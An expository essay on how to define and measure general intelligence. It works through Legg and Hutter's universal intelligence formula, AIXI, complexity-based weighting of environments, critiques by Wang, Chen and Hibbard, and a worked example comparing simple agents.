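# What a general definition of intelligence should count: goal choice, wisdom, breadth of environments, and the case of bacteria

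## What is being defined, and how can a definition be judged?

People ascribe intelligence to one another, to many animals and, more recently, to some machines. Psychologists have measured it in humans since 1905, when Alfred Binet devised the first modern test for children, but neither they nor artificial intelligence researchers have agreed on what the word means. In *Universal Intelligence*, the computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007) give a widely used definition meant to cover agents of every kind: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

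Four cases can test a definition of intelligence. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, plays superb chess and does nothing else. A bacterium swims toward food and usually reaches it. A brilliant person spends forty years ingeniously pursuing an aim worth nothing to anyone, such as sorting the pebbles of a beach by weight. A generalist, outstanding at nothing, holds down a job, raises children, mends a bicycle and learns enough of a foreign language to get by.

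Almost everyone would call the generalist intelligent, but the other cases are less clear. Whether Deep Blue qualifies depends on breadth, the variety of environments in which an agent does well. The pebble-sorter falls short if choosing good goals is part of intelligence rather than a separate matter. Anyone who thinks it is part of intelligence has to explain what makes a choice of goals good, and that brings in wisdom, meaning good judgement about which ends to pursue and how to weigh them. The bacterium is harder to place because it pursues something and succeeds. It may lack breadth, the ability to choose what it pursues, or some inner capacity that the definition leaves out.

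### Where the informal definition came from

Legg and Hutter's formal measure grew out of AIXI, Hutter's earlier mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, but they present their informal definition as a distillation of what other people had written. They collected definitions over several years, and *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists some 70 of them: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and professional groups, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. They picked out three recurring features. Intelligence belongs to an individual agent that interacts with an environment, it is related to the agent's success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. The informal definition combines these features almost word for word.

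Many psychologists define intelligence through learning, adjustment or coping with new situations. Legg and Hutter reason that this emphasis would make no sense if the agent already knew everything about its surroundings. They conclude that intelligence must show itself over a range of possibilities that the agent could not fully foresee, so the third feature of their definition is a "wide range of environments".

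This derivation has less authority than the number 70 might suggest. *Universal Intelligence* bases its working definition on ten psychologists' definitions, which Legg and Hutter chose because they saw a similar perspective in them. The definitions in the larger collection disagree considerably on the points in dispute here. Binet put judgement, or "good sense", at the centre. Cyril Burt wanted a quality that was intellectual and not emotional or moral. George Stoddard listed social value among the marks of an intelligent activity, while Robert Sternberg required only skill in attaining whatever you want to attain. By leaving the goal unspecified, Legg and Hutter side with Burt and Sternberg against Stoddard. That may be the right choice, but a survey of common features cannot justify it, because the definitions disagree on this point.

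Legg and Hutter also leave learning, reasoning and understanding out of their definition, and they give a reason for this omission. A statement signed by 52 experts describes intelligence as a general mental capability that includes reasoning, planning, abstract thought and quick learning. Legg and Hutter don't object to this list. An agent without those abilities would do badly in many environments, so the abilities are implicit in their definition. But they regard intelligence as the *effect* of such capacities, and other capacities, including some that humans lack, might produce the same effect. Naming the capacities would also mean having to define them. Lewis Terman defined intelligence as the ability to carry on abstract thinking, so his readers still need a definition of abstract thinking.

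The drawback is that an agent's internal workings count only through their effect on what it achieves. A critic can't use this definition to exclude the bacterium on the grounds that it has no thoughts. The bacterium's intelligence depends on how well it performs, which depends on what counts as success. Legg and Hutter themselves remark that if the measure were survival or number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth.

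### Agents, environments and a game with two coins

In this vocabulary, an *agent* is anything that receives signals from its surroundings and acts on them. The *environment* is everything the agent interacts with. The environment sends the agent a perception, the agent responds with an action, and the cycle repeats. Each perception consists of an observation and a *reward*, a number that indicates how good the agent's current situation is.

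The agent learns its goal through reward. A designer could build the goal in, but then each agent would have only one. A tester could explain the goal in words, but a dog, for example, would not understand. Animal trainers instead give treats for the right behaviour, and Legg and Hutter do the same with numbers. Every agent then has one fixed goal in the narrow sense of collecting as much reward as possible, but in a broader sense its goal is whatever the environment rewards, such as winning a game or solving a puzzle.

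Their example is a guessing game. In each round the environment tosses two 50-cent coins, and the player guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 will land heads before the coins settle. The player wins both coins for a correct guess and nothing otherwise. The player is the agent, the guess is the action, the settled coins are the observation, and the reward is a dollar or zero.

The rule by which an agent picks its next action from everything that has happened so far is its *policy*. Legg and Hutter write it as a function $\pi$. If $o$, $r$ and $a$ stand for observations, rewards and actions, then

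$$\pi(a_3 \mid o_1 r_1 a_1 o_2 r_2)$$

is the probability that the agent takes action $a_3$ in the third round, given the history up to that point. They put no restriction on what produces the probabilities. It could be a learning program or a person pushing buttons.

With fair coins, the probability of exactly one head is a half, and the probabilities of no heads and two heads are a quarter each. So the best policy is to guess 1 in every round, which earns an average of 50 cents. If the coins are biased and each lands heads with probability $p$, two heads appear with probability $p^2$ and one head with probability $2p(1-p)$, so guessing 2 pays better when $p$ exceeds two thirds. At $p = 0.8$, a player who always guesses 1 earns an average of 32 cents a round, and a player who always guesses 2 earns 64. A third player keeps a tally, notices the bias and switches to guessing 2.

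The tally-keeper has no advantage over the player who always guesses 1 when the coins are fair, and might even lose a few cents while working out that they are fair. The difference between the two players appears only across a range of coins. This is an argument for testing agents in many environments, since a single good performance reveals little about the agent. Legg and Hutter make the same point about chess. If the rules changed, Kasparov would still be formidable, while Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers reworked it.

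The game also shows that the framework leaves out the choice of goals. The environment issues the reward and so fixes the goal. A player who thinks coin-guessing is not worth doing still has only three actions, 0, 1 and 2, and none of them expresses that opinion. Legg and Hutter argue that an agent needs some goal, because one that pursued nothing might be intelligent in an abstract sense, but nobody could observe its intelligence and it would have no practical consequence. This is a good argument for giving the agent a goal, but it doesn't address whether an agent that picks its own goals well is more intelligent than one that picks them badly.

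Two related definitions draw the boundary elsewhere. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, called intelligence "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world", which excludes the part that comes from muscle, money or equipment. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, uses a thought experiment to show why someone might want this restriction. An ordinary person seated inside a robot of superhuman strength and speed would solve many more problems without becoming any cleverer. Wang (2019), in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, relies even less on achievement, defining intelligence as a system's capacity to adapt to its surroundings when it has "insufficient knowledge and resources" for its tasks.

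### Carnap's four criteria

Faced with several definitions, it is tempting to ask which is correct. Both Wang and Chen think this is the wrong question, and both take their reasons from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* Carnap described a procedure that he called explication: a scientist takes a vague everyday concept (the *explicandum*) and replaces it with a more exact one (the *explicatum*). Because the everyday concept has no sharp edges, nothing could make the replacement strictly true or false. It can only be more or less satisfactory, and Carnap judged that by four criteria:

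- similarity: in most cases where people used the old concept, they can use the new one;
- exactness: the rules for using the new concept are precise enough to connect it with the rest of science;
- fruitfulness: the new concept helps in formulating general laws;
- simplicity: the concept is as simple as the other three requirements permit.

A new concept need not be very similar to the one it replaces. Carnap's example, which Chen retells, is the word "fish". It once covered more or less whatever lived in the sea, including whales and seals. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept, which Carnap called *piscis*, that excludes those mammals. The new concept is less similar to the old one but far more useful. So if a definition of intelligence gives a surprising result for the pebble-sorter or the bacterium, that counts against the definition but does not refute it, and has to be weighed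 against the definition's benefits.

Wang applies the criteria to intelligence. Similarity means that the definition must fit a normal human being without relying on traits that only humans have. It must also exclude some things, and he would exclude an ordinary program that sorts a list. Exactness means not defining intelligence through equally vague words, such as "wisdom". Anyone who wants wisdom in the definition must first define it, which Wang expects to be no easier than defining intelligence. He ties fruitfulness to engineering, since a good working definition identifies which features of the human mind a builder should reproduce and which to ignore. Simplicity matters because simple concepts are easier to use.

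His own definition comes out of this exercise. "Insufficient knowledge and resources" means that the system has finite capacity and that new tasks can arrive at any moment, have deadlines, and be about anything. "Adaptation" means that the system changes within its own lifetime in response to its own experience, so the slow adaptation of a species through natural selection does not qualify. The term refers to the attempt, so Wang would still call a sensible adjustment adaptive if the future turned out unlike the past and the adjustment made things worse. The opposite of intelligence is then an ability that never changes, which is instinct in animals and computation in machines. On this account, a chess machine that runs a fixed search procedure has no intelligence, however well it plays, whereas Legg and Hutter would give it a low score. A bacterium counts as intelligent only if it learns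 during its own life.

Wang grants that Legg and Hutter's definition is admirably exact and simple, but faults it on similarity and fruitfulness. His better objection is that the ideal agent in their theory has unlimited computing power and weighs every possibility, while people do not usually call exhaustive search an intelligent way to solve a problem. Legg and Hutter reply that we do not normally judge intelligence relative to the resources used. Ordinary usage seems to support Wang, since nearly every intelligence test has a time limit. He also complains that in their framework an agent's actions can change its rewards but not its environment. This looks mistaken, because each new observation may depend on everything the agent has done before, and only the underlying law of the environment stays fixed.

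The *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* published replies to Wang in Monett, Lewis and colleagues' *Special Issue "On Defining Artificial Intelligence"* (2020). In *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Crosby and Shevlin (2020) appealed to similarity, asking him to give success at tasks a slightly larger role because that is how we talk about animals and human experts. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, Rapaport (2020) objected that Wang's stated aim was to mark out AI as a field of research, but that he had defined only "intelligence" and offered only one theory of what intelligence is.

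### Six definitions compared

Unlike Wang, Chen wants a definition that allows a fair comparison between humans and machines. He judges six candidate definitions by the same four criteria.

| Intelligence as | What Chen credits | Chief fault, according to Chen |
|---|---|---|
| Score on IQ tests | Exact wording, long usefulness in psychology | Leaves out infants and animals; a machine can excel at the test alone |
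| Solving complex problems | Simple, close to how AI researchers measure progress | "Complex" means different things for different solvers |
| Maximising reward | Simple | Favours grabbing a small reward now over waiting for a larger one |
| Adapting to environments | Simple, near to a consensus among experts | Too broad: bacteria adapt |
| Learning efficiently (François Chollet's proposal) | Testable | Children may learn better than adults, so intelligence would fall with age |
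| Predicting | Testable and simple | A weather-forecasting system would qualify |

Chen puts Legg and Hutter in the same row as Wang, which obscures a difference, since Wang restricts intelligence to learning within a lifetime in order to exclude inherited responses. Chen also cites a survey by Dagmar Monett and Colin Lewis in which 56% of respondents agreed or strongly agreed with Wang's definition, the best result among nine definitions. That is decent evidence that the definition is similar to how specialists use the word, but it is not evidence on the other three criteria.

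Chen's own proposal adds a clause to the definition in the last row, making intelligence the ability "to predict the future accurately and to benefit from that prediction". If two people foresee rain and only one takes an umbrella, a pure prediction account would rate them equally, but Chen's rates the one with the umbrella higher. His definition excludes the weather system because it gains nothing from its forecasts. He expects it to exclude the bacterium too, because an agent must be able to evaluate its own state. He concedes that the extra clause makes the definition somewhat less simple.

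Chen's definition is probably also less exact, although he claims the opposite. He argues that it matches human prediction more closely, but that is a point about similarity. What counts as a "benefit" depends on what the agent values. Chen accepts this, and allows that a person who sacrifices herself for her family may be acting intelligently by her own values. So the pebble-sorter, who values sorted pebbles and gets them, easily passes Chen's test.

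Wang and Chen thus apply the same criteria and arrive at different definitions, though neither has necessarily made a mistake. Wang says the final choice is a kind of weighted sum in which each researcher sets the weights. He wants guidance for building a system, so he cares about mechanism. Chen wants to score people and machines on one scale, so he counts ease of testing as part of fruitfulness. Legg and Hutter want a measure that covers any agent, so they are reluctant to mention mechanism at all.

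Carnap found that disputes over probability came from two different everyday concepts, degree of confirmation and long-run frequency, and he argued that no single broader concept could cover both. "Intelligence" may be in a similar position, with one concept concerning what an agent can achieve and another concerning how it goes about it. The criteria still rule out many definitions. Chen gives the example of defining intelligence as the time someone needs to run 100 metres, which is exact and simple but unrelated to what people usually mean by the word.

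### A definition is not a test

Edwin Boring, a psychologist, wrote in 1923 that intelligence is what intelligence tests measure. Legg and Hutter find the remark less flippant than it sounds, because a concept and the way people measure it are closely tied. However, they offer a definition, not a practical test. They use an analogy with randomness to answer the possible objection that a good definition should also make intelligence easy to measure. Mathematicians define a random sequence, roughly, as one with no regularity that could be used to compress it. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity, so statisticians run a battery of tests. If they instead defined "random" as "passes the battery", they would have to call a sequence random even if someone had built it with a regular pattern and tailored it to pass every test.

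A test can be good evidence of intelligence in people but not in machines. Wang points out that IQ tests work fairly well for people because people start with similar innate abilities, so whoever solves more of the problems has probably learned better. But a designer can build a machine only for the test, and then a high score is no longer evidence that the machine learns well. Similarly, skill at chess was reasonable evidence of a good mind as long as all the players were human. Deep Blue changed that, even though nobody had changed their idea of what intelligence is.

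Legg and Hutter conclude that researchers should state the concept as cleanly as possible and then look for better tests, even if no test ever captures it fully. Their formal score is an extreme case, since no computer can calculate it exactly. Chen would consider this a weakness, because a definition is less fruitful if nobody can practically test it. Legg and Hutter accept the limitation and leave it to later work to approximate the score with a practical test on a finite sample of environments.

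## How does a breadth-based definition score an agent?

Legg and Hutter turn the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" into a single number, which they call *universal intelligence* and define as

$$\Upsilon(\pi) := \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy, $\mu$ is an environment and $E$ is the set of environments that count. $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward the agent can expect in $\mu$, and $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of $\mu$, which is larger for simpler environments. The score is the sum of these expected rewards, each multiplied by the weight of its environment, much like a weighted exam average. Most of the complications arise because there are infinitely many environments.

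### Expected reward in one environment

Formally, an environment is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward, given everything that has happened so far. The two-coin game is one such rule.

How to add up the rewards over time is less obvious. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round. A second agent explores for 80 rounds, earning only 0.2 a round, and then earns 1.0 a round after that. After 100 rounds the first agent has 90 and the second has 36. The second catches up in round 640 and leads from then on. So which agent is better depends on how much weight the definition gives to distant rewards.

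Researchers usually handle this with a discount rate $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and multiply a reward that is $i$ rounds away by $\gamma^i$. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a reward of 0.7 counts as 0.42 if it is ten rounds away and as 0.004 if it is a hundred rounds away. In effect the agent looks about $1/(1-\gamma) = 20$ rounds ahead. Legg and Hutter reject this for a universal measure because any fixed horizon is too short for some task: looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. It would also leave them with a different measure of intelligence for each value of $\gamma$. They considered a discount of $1/i^2$, which makes the horizon grow with the agent's age, a bit like a forty-year-old who plans for perhaps the next forty years. But they settled on something simpler, which is to admit only environments whose rewards can never total more than 1:

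$$V_{\mu}^{\pi} := \mathbf{E}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} r_i\right) \le 1$$

The $\mathbf{E}$ stands for the expected value, an average over everything that could happen when this agent interacts with this environment. An environment that gives a reward of 1/2 for a correct answer in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on satisfies the condition, but one that gives 0.9 in every round doesn't. Each environment now has its own trade-off between early and late reward built in. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) instead keeps the discount in the formula, to make clear that the sum is finite.

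*A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2006) defends the limit on total reward against the objection that the real world has no such limit. It argues that reward for a particular agent is an interpretation of the state of the world, like the pain of touching something hot, and not part of the universe itself. The most accurate model would therefore place a separate goal system between the agent and the world, and the limit would belong to that system. The paper treats the goal system as part of the environment to keep the mathematics simple, which matters later for the question of who sets the goals.

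### Which environments belong to the set

Legg and Hutter want $E$ to be as large as possible, but they can't include every conceivable rule. There are uncountably many, and most have no finite description and have so little structure that an agent could learn almost nothing. So they require the environment to be *computable*, which means a computer program can work out its probabilities.

Requiring environments to be computable still allows chance. The definition only needs a program that gives the probability of each outcome, and a very short program can assign one half each to heads and tails, even though no program generates a typical sequence of coin tosses. Legg and Hutter also point out that no known law of physics, including the laws of quantum mechanics, is incomputable in this sense. If physicists did discover an incomputable process, computable approximations would still describe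 most situations extremely accurately, so this part of the definition seems fairly safe.

### Why simple environments weigh more

An infinite set of environments can't have equal weights. Equal positive weights would add up to infinity, and weights of zero would make every score zero. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler environments. They justify this by Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data.

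Legg and Hutter give the example of a typical intelligence test question: what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8? Nearly everyone answers 10. But the formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for $k = 1$ to 4, and its next value is 58. Both answers fit the data equally well, so a person who says 10 must be relying on something besides the data. Legg and Hutter take this as evidence that using Occam's razor is part of intelligence, even though definitions of intelligence rarely mention it.

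Legg and Hutter use a second example to explain why they score *expected* success. A questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to them one at a time and asks "Yes or no?" The player receives the note after every "yes" and loses it after every "no". By round 13 any sensible player says "yes", but in that round a "yes" gets the player shot. Someone not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say "no" and survive. Legg and Hutter still regard "yes" as the intelligent answer, because it was the most likely to succeed given what the player knew. A measure of intelligence should therefore reward good use of Occam's razor on average, even though it sometimes leads to disaster. Giving more weight to simple environments does this, because an agent that expects simple patterns will then usually be right.

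*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The reasoning behind that appeal does seem to have a gap. People write number-sequence questions to have simple answers, so the questions reflect what test-writers expect, not how often the world is simple. The reasoning is also somewhat circular, since expecting simplicity raises an agent's score partly because the score gives simple environments more weight. The number-sequence example does show that people need some preference among hypotheses that fit the data, and a preference for simplicity is the obvious candidate.

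### Kolmogorov complexity

To turn "simpler" into a number, Legg and Hutter use *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces a given description. For a string of binary digits $x$,

$$K(x) := \min_{p} \{\, l(p) : \mathcal{U}(p) = x \,\}$$

where $p$ is a program, $l(p)$ is its length in bits and $\mathcal{U}$ is the *reference machine*, the universal computer that runs it. A string of a trillion zeros has a low complexity, because a very short program can print a zero a trillion times. An irregular string of the same length almost certainly has a high complexity, because there aren't enough short programs to go round. For any given length, fewer than one string in a thousand has a program that is more than ten bits shorter than the string itself.

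The same idea applies to environments. Mathematicians can list all the computable environments in a numbered sequence, and $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs $\mu$'s number in that sequence. The weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$ halves with every additional bit, so an environment that takes 3 bits to specify has a weight of 1/8, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. Halving is natural because someone who picks each bit by tossing a coin has a probability of $2^{-n}$ of producing a particular program of $n$ bits.

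Legg and Hutter use a "prefix" machine, on which no valid program is the beginning of another valid program, so that the weights add up to at most 1. If every string of bits were a valid program, there would be $2^n$ programs of length $n$, each with a weight of $2^{-n}$. The programs of each length would have a combined weight of 1, and the total over all lengths would be infinite. The total reward from any environment is also at most 1, so universal intelligence always lies between 0 and 1.

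Program lengths depend on the reference machine, but the lengths on any two machines differ by at most a fixed number of bits, because each can run a program that imitates the other. How much this difference affects the scores depends on which environments should count.

A more immediate problem is that nobody can compute $K$ in general. Confirming that a program is the shortest one with a certain output requires knowing what every shorter program produces. Some of those programs run forever, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can identify them. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) gives this obstacle, called the halting problem, as the reason universal intelligence is incomputable. It is still possible to reason about the scores of simple agents.

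### Complexity is not difficulty

Legg and Hutter warn against reading the weights as counting easy problems more than hard ones, because a complex environment can be easy. They describe an extremely complex environment, with a rich set of relationships between the agent's actions and observations, that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. The agent has little hope of predicting what it will observe next, but the environment is as easy as possible because doing nothing is an optimal policy. Environments like this raise every agent's score by the same amount, so they don't separate good agents from bad ones.

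Legg and Hutter consider a problem difficult if even its simplest good solution is complex. They could have based the weights on difficulty, but Occam's razor applies to hypotheses about how the environment works. An agent has to form these hypotheses whether or not every detail turns out to affect its reward. To reward the use of Occam's razor, the weights must therefore depend on the complexity of the environment.

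*Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) describes this as a recurring problem with turning the formula into a test, because the weights do not measure difficulty. The objection has some force, but weights based on difficulty in Legg and Hutter's sense would not obviously work better. They measure difficulty only by the length of the solution, and a fairly short program could in principle play perfect chess by searching every possible continuation of the game. Chess would therefore count as rather easy, even though the program would need an absurd amount of time. A measure that matched what people mean by "hard" would have to include computing time, and Legg and Hutter deliberately leave resources out of their definition.

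### A ranking of agents

Legg and Hutter test their formula by checking whether it ranks simple agents in a sensible order. An agent that acts at random ranks lowest, apart from agents that are trying to fail. It scores above zero because some environments give high rewards whatever the agent does. But it can't exploit even the most obvious regularity, so it gets little reward in most environments.

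Deep Blue earns a lot of reward at chess but little in any other environment. Chess takes a fairly long program to describe, so it has a small weight in the score, and Deep Blue's universal intelligence is therefore very low.

The next agent is a basic learner that keeps a table of the average reward that followed each combination of observation and action. When it sees a familiar observation, it takes the action with the highest average reward 90% of the time and acts at random the other 10%. This is a very crude form of learning, but Legg and Hutter argue that almost every environment has some structure that such an agent can use, so it should outscore the random agent. It should also outscore Deep Blue, which misses trivial regularities in some of the simplest environments.

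To show what this learner lacks, the paper describes an environment with two actions, *up* and *down*, and nothing to observe. In round $k$ the agent gets a reward of $2^{-k}$ if its latest action differs from the one before, and nothing otherwise. The best policy is to alternate. The table learner can't discover this, because its table doesn't record its previous action. It probably does worse here than the random agent. Once an action has been rewarded, the table learner tends to repeat it and gets nothing, while the random agent switches half the time by chance. The table learner ranks higher only because it does better in nearly all other environments.

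An agent with a longer memory solves the problem. It keeps the same kind of statistics, but separately for each combination of the last two actions, observations and rewards, so it can learn that *up* is rewarded after *down* and *down* after *up*. Legg and Hutter argue that it can adapt to every regularity the basic learner can, and to others, so in general it will score higher. This is plausible but not quite a proof. More statistics take longer to collect, so the agent with the longer memory may learn more slowly where one step of memory is enough. It scores higher only if the reward it gains from the extra regularities exceeds the reward it loses by learning more slowly, summed over all environments with their weights.

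Memory alone doesn't help in another environment, a playground slide. At the bottom, the agent can rest, for a reward of $2^{-k-4}$ in round $k$, or climb, for no reward. After a climb, it slides down in the next round whatever it does, for a reward of $2^{-k}$, where $k$ is the number of that next round. Resting in rounds 1 and 2 gives 1/32 + 1/64 = 3/64. Climbing in round 1 and sliding in round 2 gives 0 + 1/4 = 16/64, more than five times as much. But an agent that considers only the next reward compares 1/32 with 0 and stays at the bottom, except when one of its occasional random actions is a climb.

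Legg and Hutter therefore define an agent that plans two steps ahead. It estimates the next two rewards, assuming it will make the best choice at the second step, and picks the action with the highest sum. This agent climbs, but it still needs its memory to track whether it has just climbed, because the environment gives it no observations.

Legg and Hutter do not give humans a score. People would quickly spot the pattern in very simple environments, but much of the human brain is specialised for information from human senses, and the set $E$ contains environments unlike any on earth. Legg and Hutter wonder whether a human would score much higher than some learning algorithms, and say this is difficult to know without experiments.

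The ranking depends only on what agents do, so two agents with the same $\pi$ have the same score. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a convincing conversation by looking up every reply in a gigantic table, and argued that it would have no real intelligence. Someone could raise the same objection to universal intelligence. Legg and Hutter accept that a table would count as intelligent if it really did succeed in a huge range of environments.

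### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

At the top of the ranking is AIXI, which is easiest to understand through another way of writing the formula. Let $\xi$ be the mixture of all environments, each with its usual weight:

$$\xi := \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \mu, \qquad \Upsilon(\pi) = V_{\xi}^{\pi}$$

An agent's universal intelligence is the reward it can expect when its environment is picked at random, with probability equal to the environment's weight, and it has to act without knowing which one was picked. AIXI is the policy with the highest expected reward.

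AIXI starts by treating each environment's weight as the probability that it is in that environment. After every perception, it multiplies each environment's probability by the chance that the environment would have produced that perception, then rescales the results. If *up* earned a reward in one round but not in the next, AIXI rules out every environment in which *up* always earns one. It then considers every action it could take, every response the remaining environments could give, its own best reply to each response, and so on. It takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

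*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Legg and Hutter, explains how this procedure deals with exploration. AIXI needs no special instruction to try new things. When it is uncertain, an action that reveals how the environment works has a high expected value because it can lead to more reward later. AIXI stops exploring once it knows enough that exploring no longer increases its expected reward.

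AIXI earns the highest *weighted average* reward across environments, but Genewein and colleagues make clear that it doesn't earn the highest reward in every one. Suppose an agent has to choose between two unmarked doors, one leading to plentiful reward and the other to none, with no way back. In a second environment, the doors are swapped. An agent that always takes the left door does perfectly in one environment and terribly in the other, and AIXI can only guess which door to take.

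AIXI ranks first partly by construction, since it maximises the quantity that the formula measures. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* adds the condition that AIXI and the score must use the same reference machine. Legg and Hutter also cite a proof that AIXI converges to optimal performance in any environment where a general agent can do so. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), researchers had conjectured that AIXI would eventually act optimally in every computable environment, but this turned out to be false. With badly chosen initial weights, AIXI may never come to act optimally, although additional exploration can alleviate the problem. So a very high score guarantees good average performance under the chosen weights, but not success in every environment.

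No computer can run AIXI, because it needs the incomputable quantity $K$ and a search through every possible future. Programmers can approximate it, but Genewein and colleagues note that steady gains in intelligence from brute-force approximations require very rapidly growing computing power. They also point out that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so the fair comparison is with another system's learning method rather than a trained system.

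### An example with four environments

A small calculation with invented numbers shows what the weights do. It assumes that only four environments exist. In the first, the same action always earns reward. In the second, the agent earns reward by alternating between two actions. In the third, it earns reward by climbing a gradient, such as moving toward a stronger smell. The fourth is chess. The rewards are fractions of the most an agent could earn.

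The random agent and the chess specialist do equally well outside chess. The third agent has no table. Its only rule is to repeat an action that has just brought a reward and otherwise switch. A swimming bacterium does something similar. The fourth agent is a learner with a memory of two steps.

| Agent | One action pays (weight 1/8) | Alternating pays (1/16) | Climbing a gradient pays (1/32) | Chess (1/4096) | Weighted total | Plain average |
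|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random agent | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.0969 | 0.275 |
| Chess specialist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.0971 | 0.525 |
| Repeat-or-switch rule | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1844 | 0.6 |
| Two-step learner | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.2063 | 0.7 |

Perfect chess raises the specialist's total by only 1/4096, or about 0.0002. The random agent could gain as much by improving its reward in the simplest environment from 0.5 to 0.502. Even this example overstates the weight of chess, because 1/4096 corresponds to a 12-bit program. A program for a real chess environment would have to state the rules and supply an opponent, which would surely take hundreds of bits.

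*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) similarly objects that, under the full formula, an agent's score depends almost completely on environments with a complexity of 100 or less, even though almost all environments are more complex than that. The general point must be right, because the weights add up to at most 1, so beyond some level of complexity the remaining environments together can hardly affect the score. The figure of 100 is less certain, because complex environments are extremely numerous, even though each has negligible weight, and the cut-off depends on the reference machine.

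The weights can also give a narrower agent a higher score. An agent that earned the full reward in the simplest environment and nothing in the other three would score 0.125, well above the chess specialist's 0.0971. Yet it would be narrower than the chess specialist by any ordinary standard, and its one ability would be trivial. The formula favours agents that do well in simple environments. These agents are usually generalists, because any flexible learner picks up simple regularities.

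The repeat-or-switch rule scores about 89% of the two-step learner's total. The learner gains 0.0281 over the rule because it can alternate, but loses 0.0063 in the simplest environment, where it occasionally tries the wrong action while the rule keeps repeating the right one. In the full formula, the learner would make more small gains in many other environments where the rule fails. But as long as a few very simple environments have most of the weight, a very simple agent can get a large share of the available score.

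With equal weights, the four agents stay in the same order, but the gaps between their scores change. The chess specialist, which had scored almost the same as the random agent, now scores 0.525, close to the repeat-or-switch rule's 0.6. For the specialist to match the rule under the weighted formula, chess would need a weight of 0.0875, which is more than the weight of the alternating environment.

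Equal weights make the result depend on how the tester draws up the list of environments, though they may look fairer to anyone who thinks that chess takes more intelligence than finding the rewarded action. If the tester adds chess against a different opponent as a fifth environment, and the specialist wins there too while the others score zero, the specialist's average rises to 0.62 and the two-step learner's falls to 0.56. The specialist then takes first place, even though it can do nothing but play chess.

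## Which environments should count, and how much?

To keep the choice of environments from deciding the result, the tester could include every environment up to a certain size and count them all equally. Nobody could then skew the result by adding an extra chess opponent. But this kind of average can give every agent exactly the same score.

### No Free Lunch

Suppose an environment fixes in advance how three coins will land and gives the player one point for each correct guess. There are eight such environments, one for each sequence of heads and tails. A player who always guesses heads averages 1.5 points across the eight. A player who starts with heads and then repeats whatever the last coin showed also averages 1.5. This player scores 3 points on heads-heads-heads and 2 on tails-tails-tails, but 0 on tails-heads-tails. Every rule for guessing averages exactly 1.5, because after any run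 of coins half of the remaining sequences continue with heads and half with tails.

David Wolpert and William Macready proved a general result of this kind for optimisation algorithms in 1997, known as the No Free Lunch theorem. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, extended it to agents and rewards. He replaced Legg and Hutter's computable environments with finite-state machines, in which the current state and the agent's action determine the next state, the observation and the reward. He gave equal weight to all machines with the same number of states, and assumed that no machine enters the same state twice. Under these assumptions, every agent gets the same score, which is the unweighted average of the possible rewards.

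His proof pairs environments that are identical except that one particular action in one particular state gives a reward of 0 in the first and 1 in the second. The agent can't tell them apart until it has taken that action in that state, so it does so equally often in both. Since the state never recurs, the agent can't use what it has learned about it. The same holds for every state, every action and every pair of rewards, so no way of choosing actions gets more reward than the average.

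Hibbard's assumption that states never recur matters a lot. There are four possible environments with one state and two actions, where each action always gives a reward of 1 or always gives 0. Over ten rounds, a random agent averages 5 points across them. The repeat-or-switch rule from the four-environment example scores 10, 10, 9 and 0, an average of 7.25. So equal weights favour an agent that responds to its rewards if situations recur. Hibbard defends his assumption with the second law of thermodynamics, which implies that the universe never returns to exactly the same state. But he also points out that people learn from situations that are only similar to earlier ones. Similarity doesn't help in his uniform average, because an environment's past behaviour carries no information about its future behaviour.

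Legg and Hutter reply to critics who cite No Free Lunch that the theorem assumes a uniform distribution, and theirs isn't uniform. They allow that some broader theorem might limit the score of computable agents, but they know of none. Their reply is correct. But wherever equal weights would make all agents tie, any difference between two scores comes from the unequal weights, so the particular weights chosen need to be justified.

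### A reference machine with chess built in

Legg and Hutter weight environments by program length, which depends on the reference machine. They acknowledged that a different machine can change the relative intelligence of agents. They expected the change to be minor for highly intelligent agents if both machines are simple, and they found the ranking of their simple agents "not particularly sensitive to natural choices of reference machine".

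Hibbard showed that an unnatural choice of reference machine can make an agent's score depend almost entirely on one environment. We can modify any ordinary reference machine so that the program "1" is the chess environment. Programs that start with one to ten 0s followed by a 1 produce nothing. If a program starts with eleven 0s, the modified machine runs the rest as the original machine would. The modified machine is still universal, because it can run every original program with eleven 0s in front. But chess now has a one-bit program and a weight of 1/2, and all other environments together weigh less than 1/1000. An agent's score is therefore within a thousandth of half its expected reward at chess. Deep Blue then outranks any agent that plays noticeably worse chess, however versatile that agent is.

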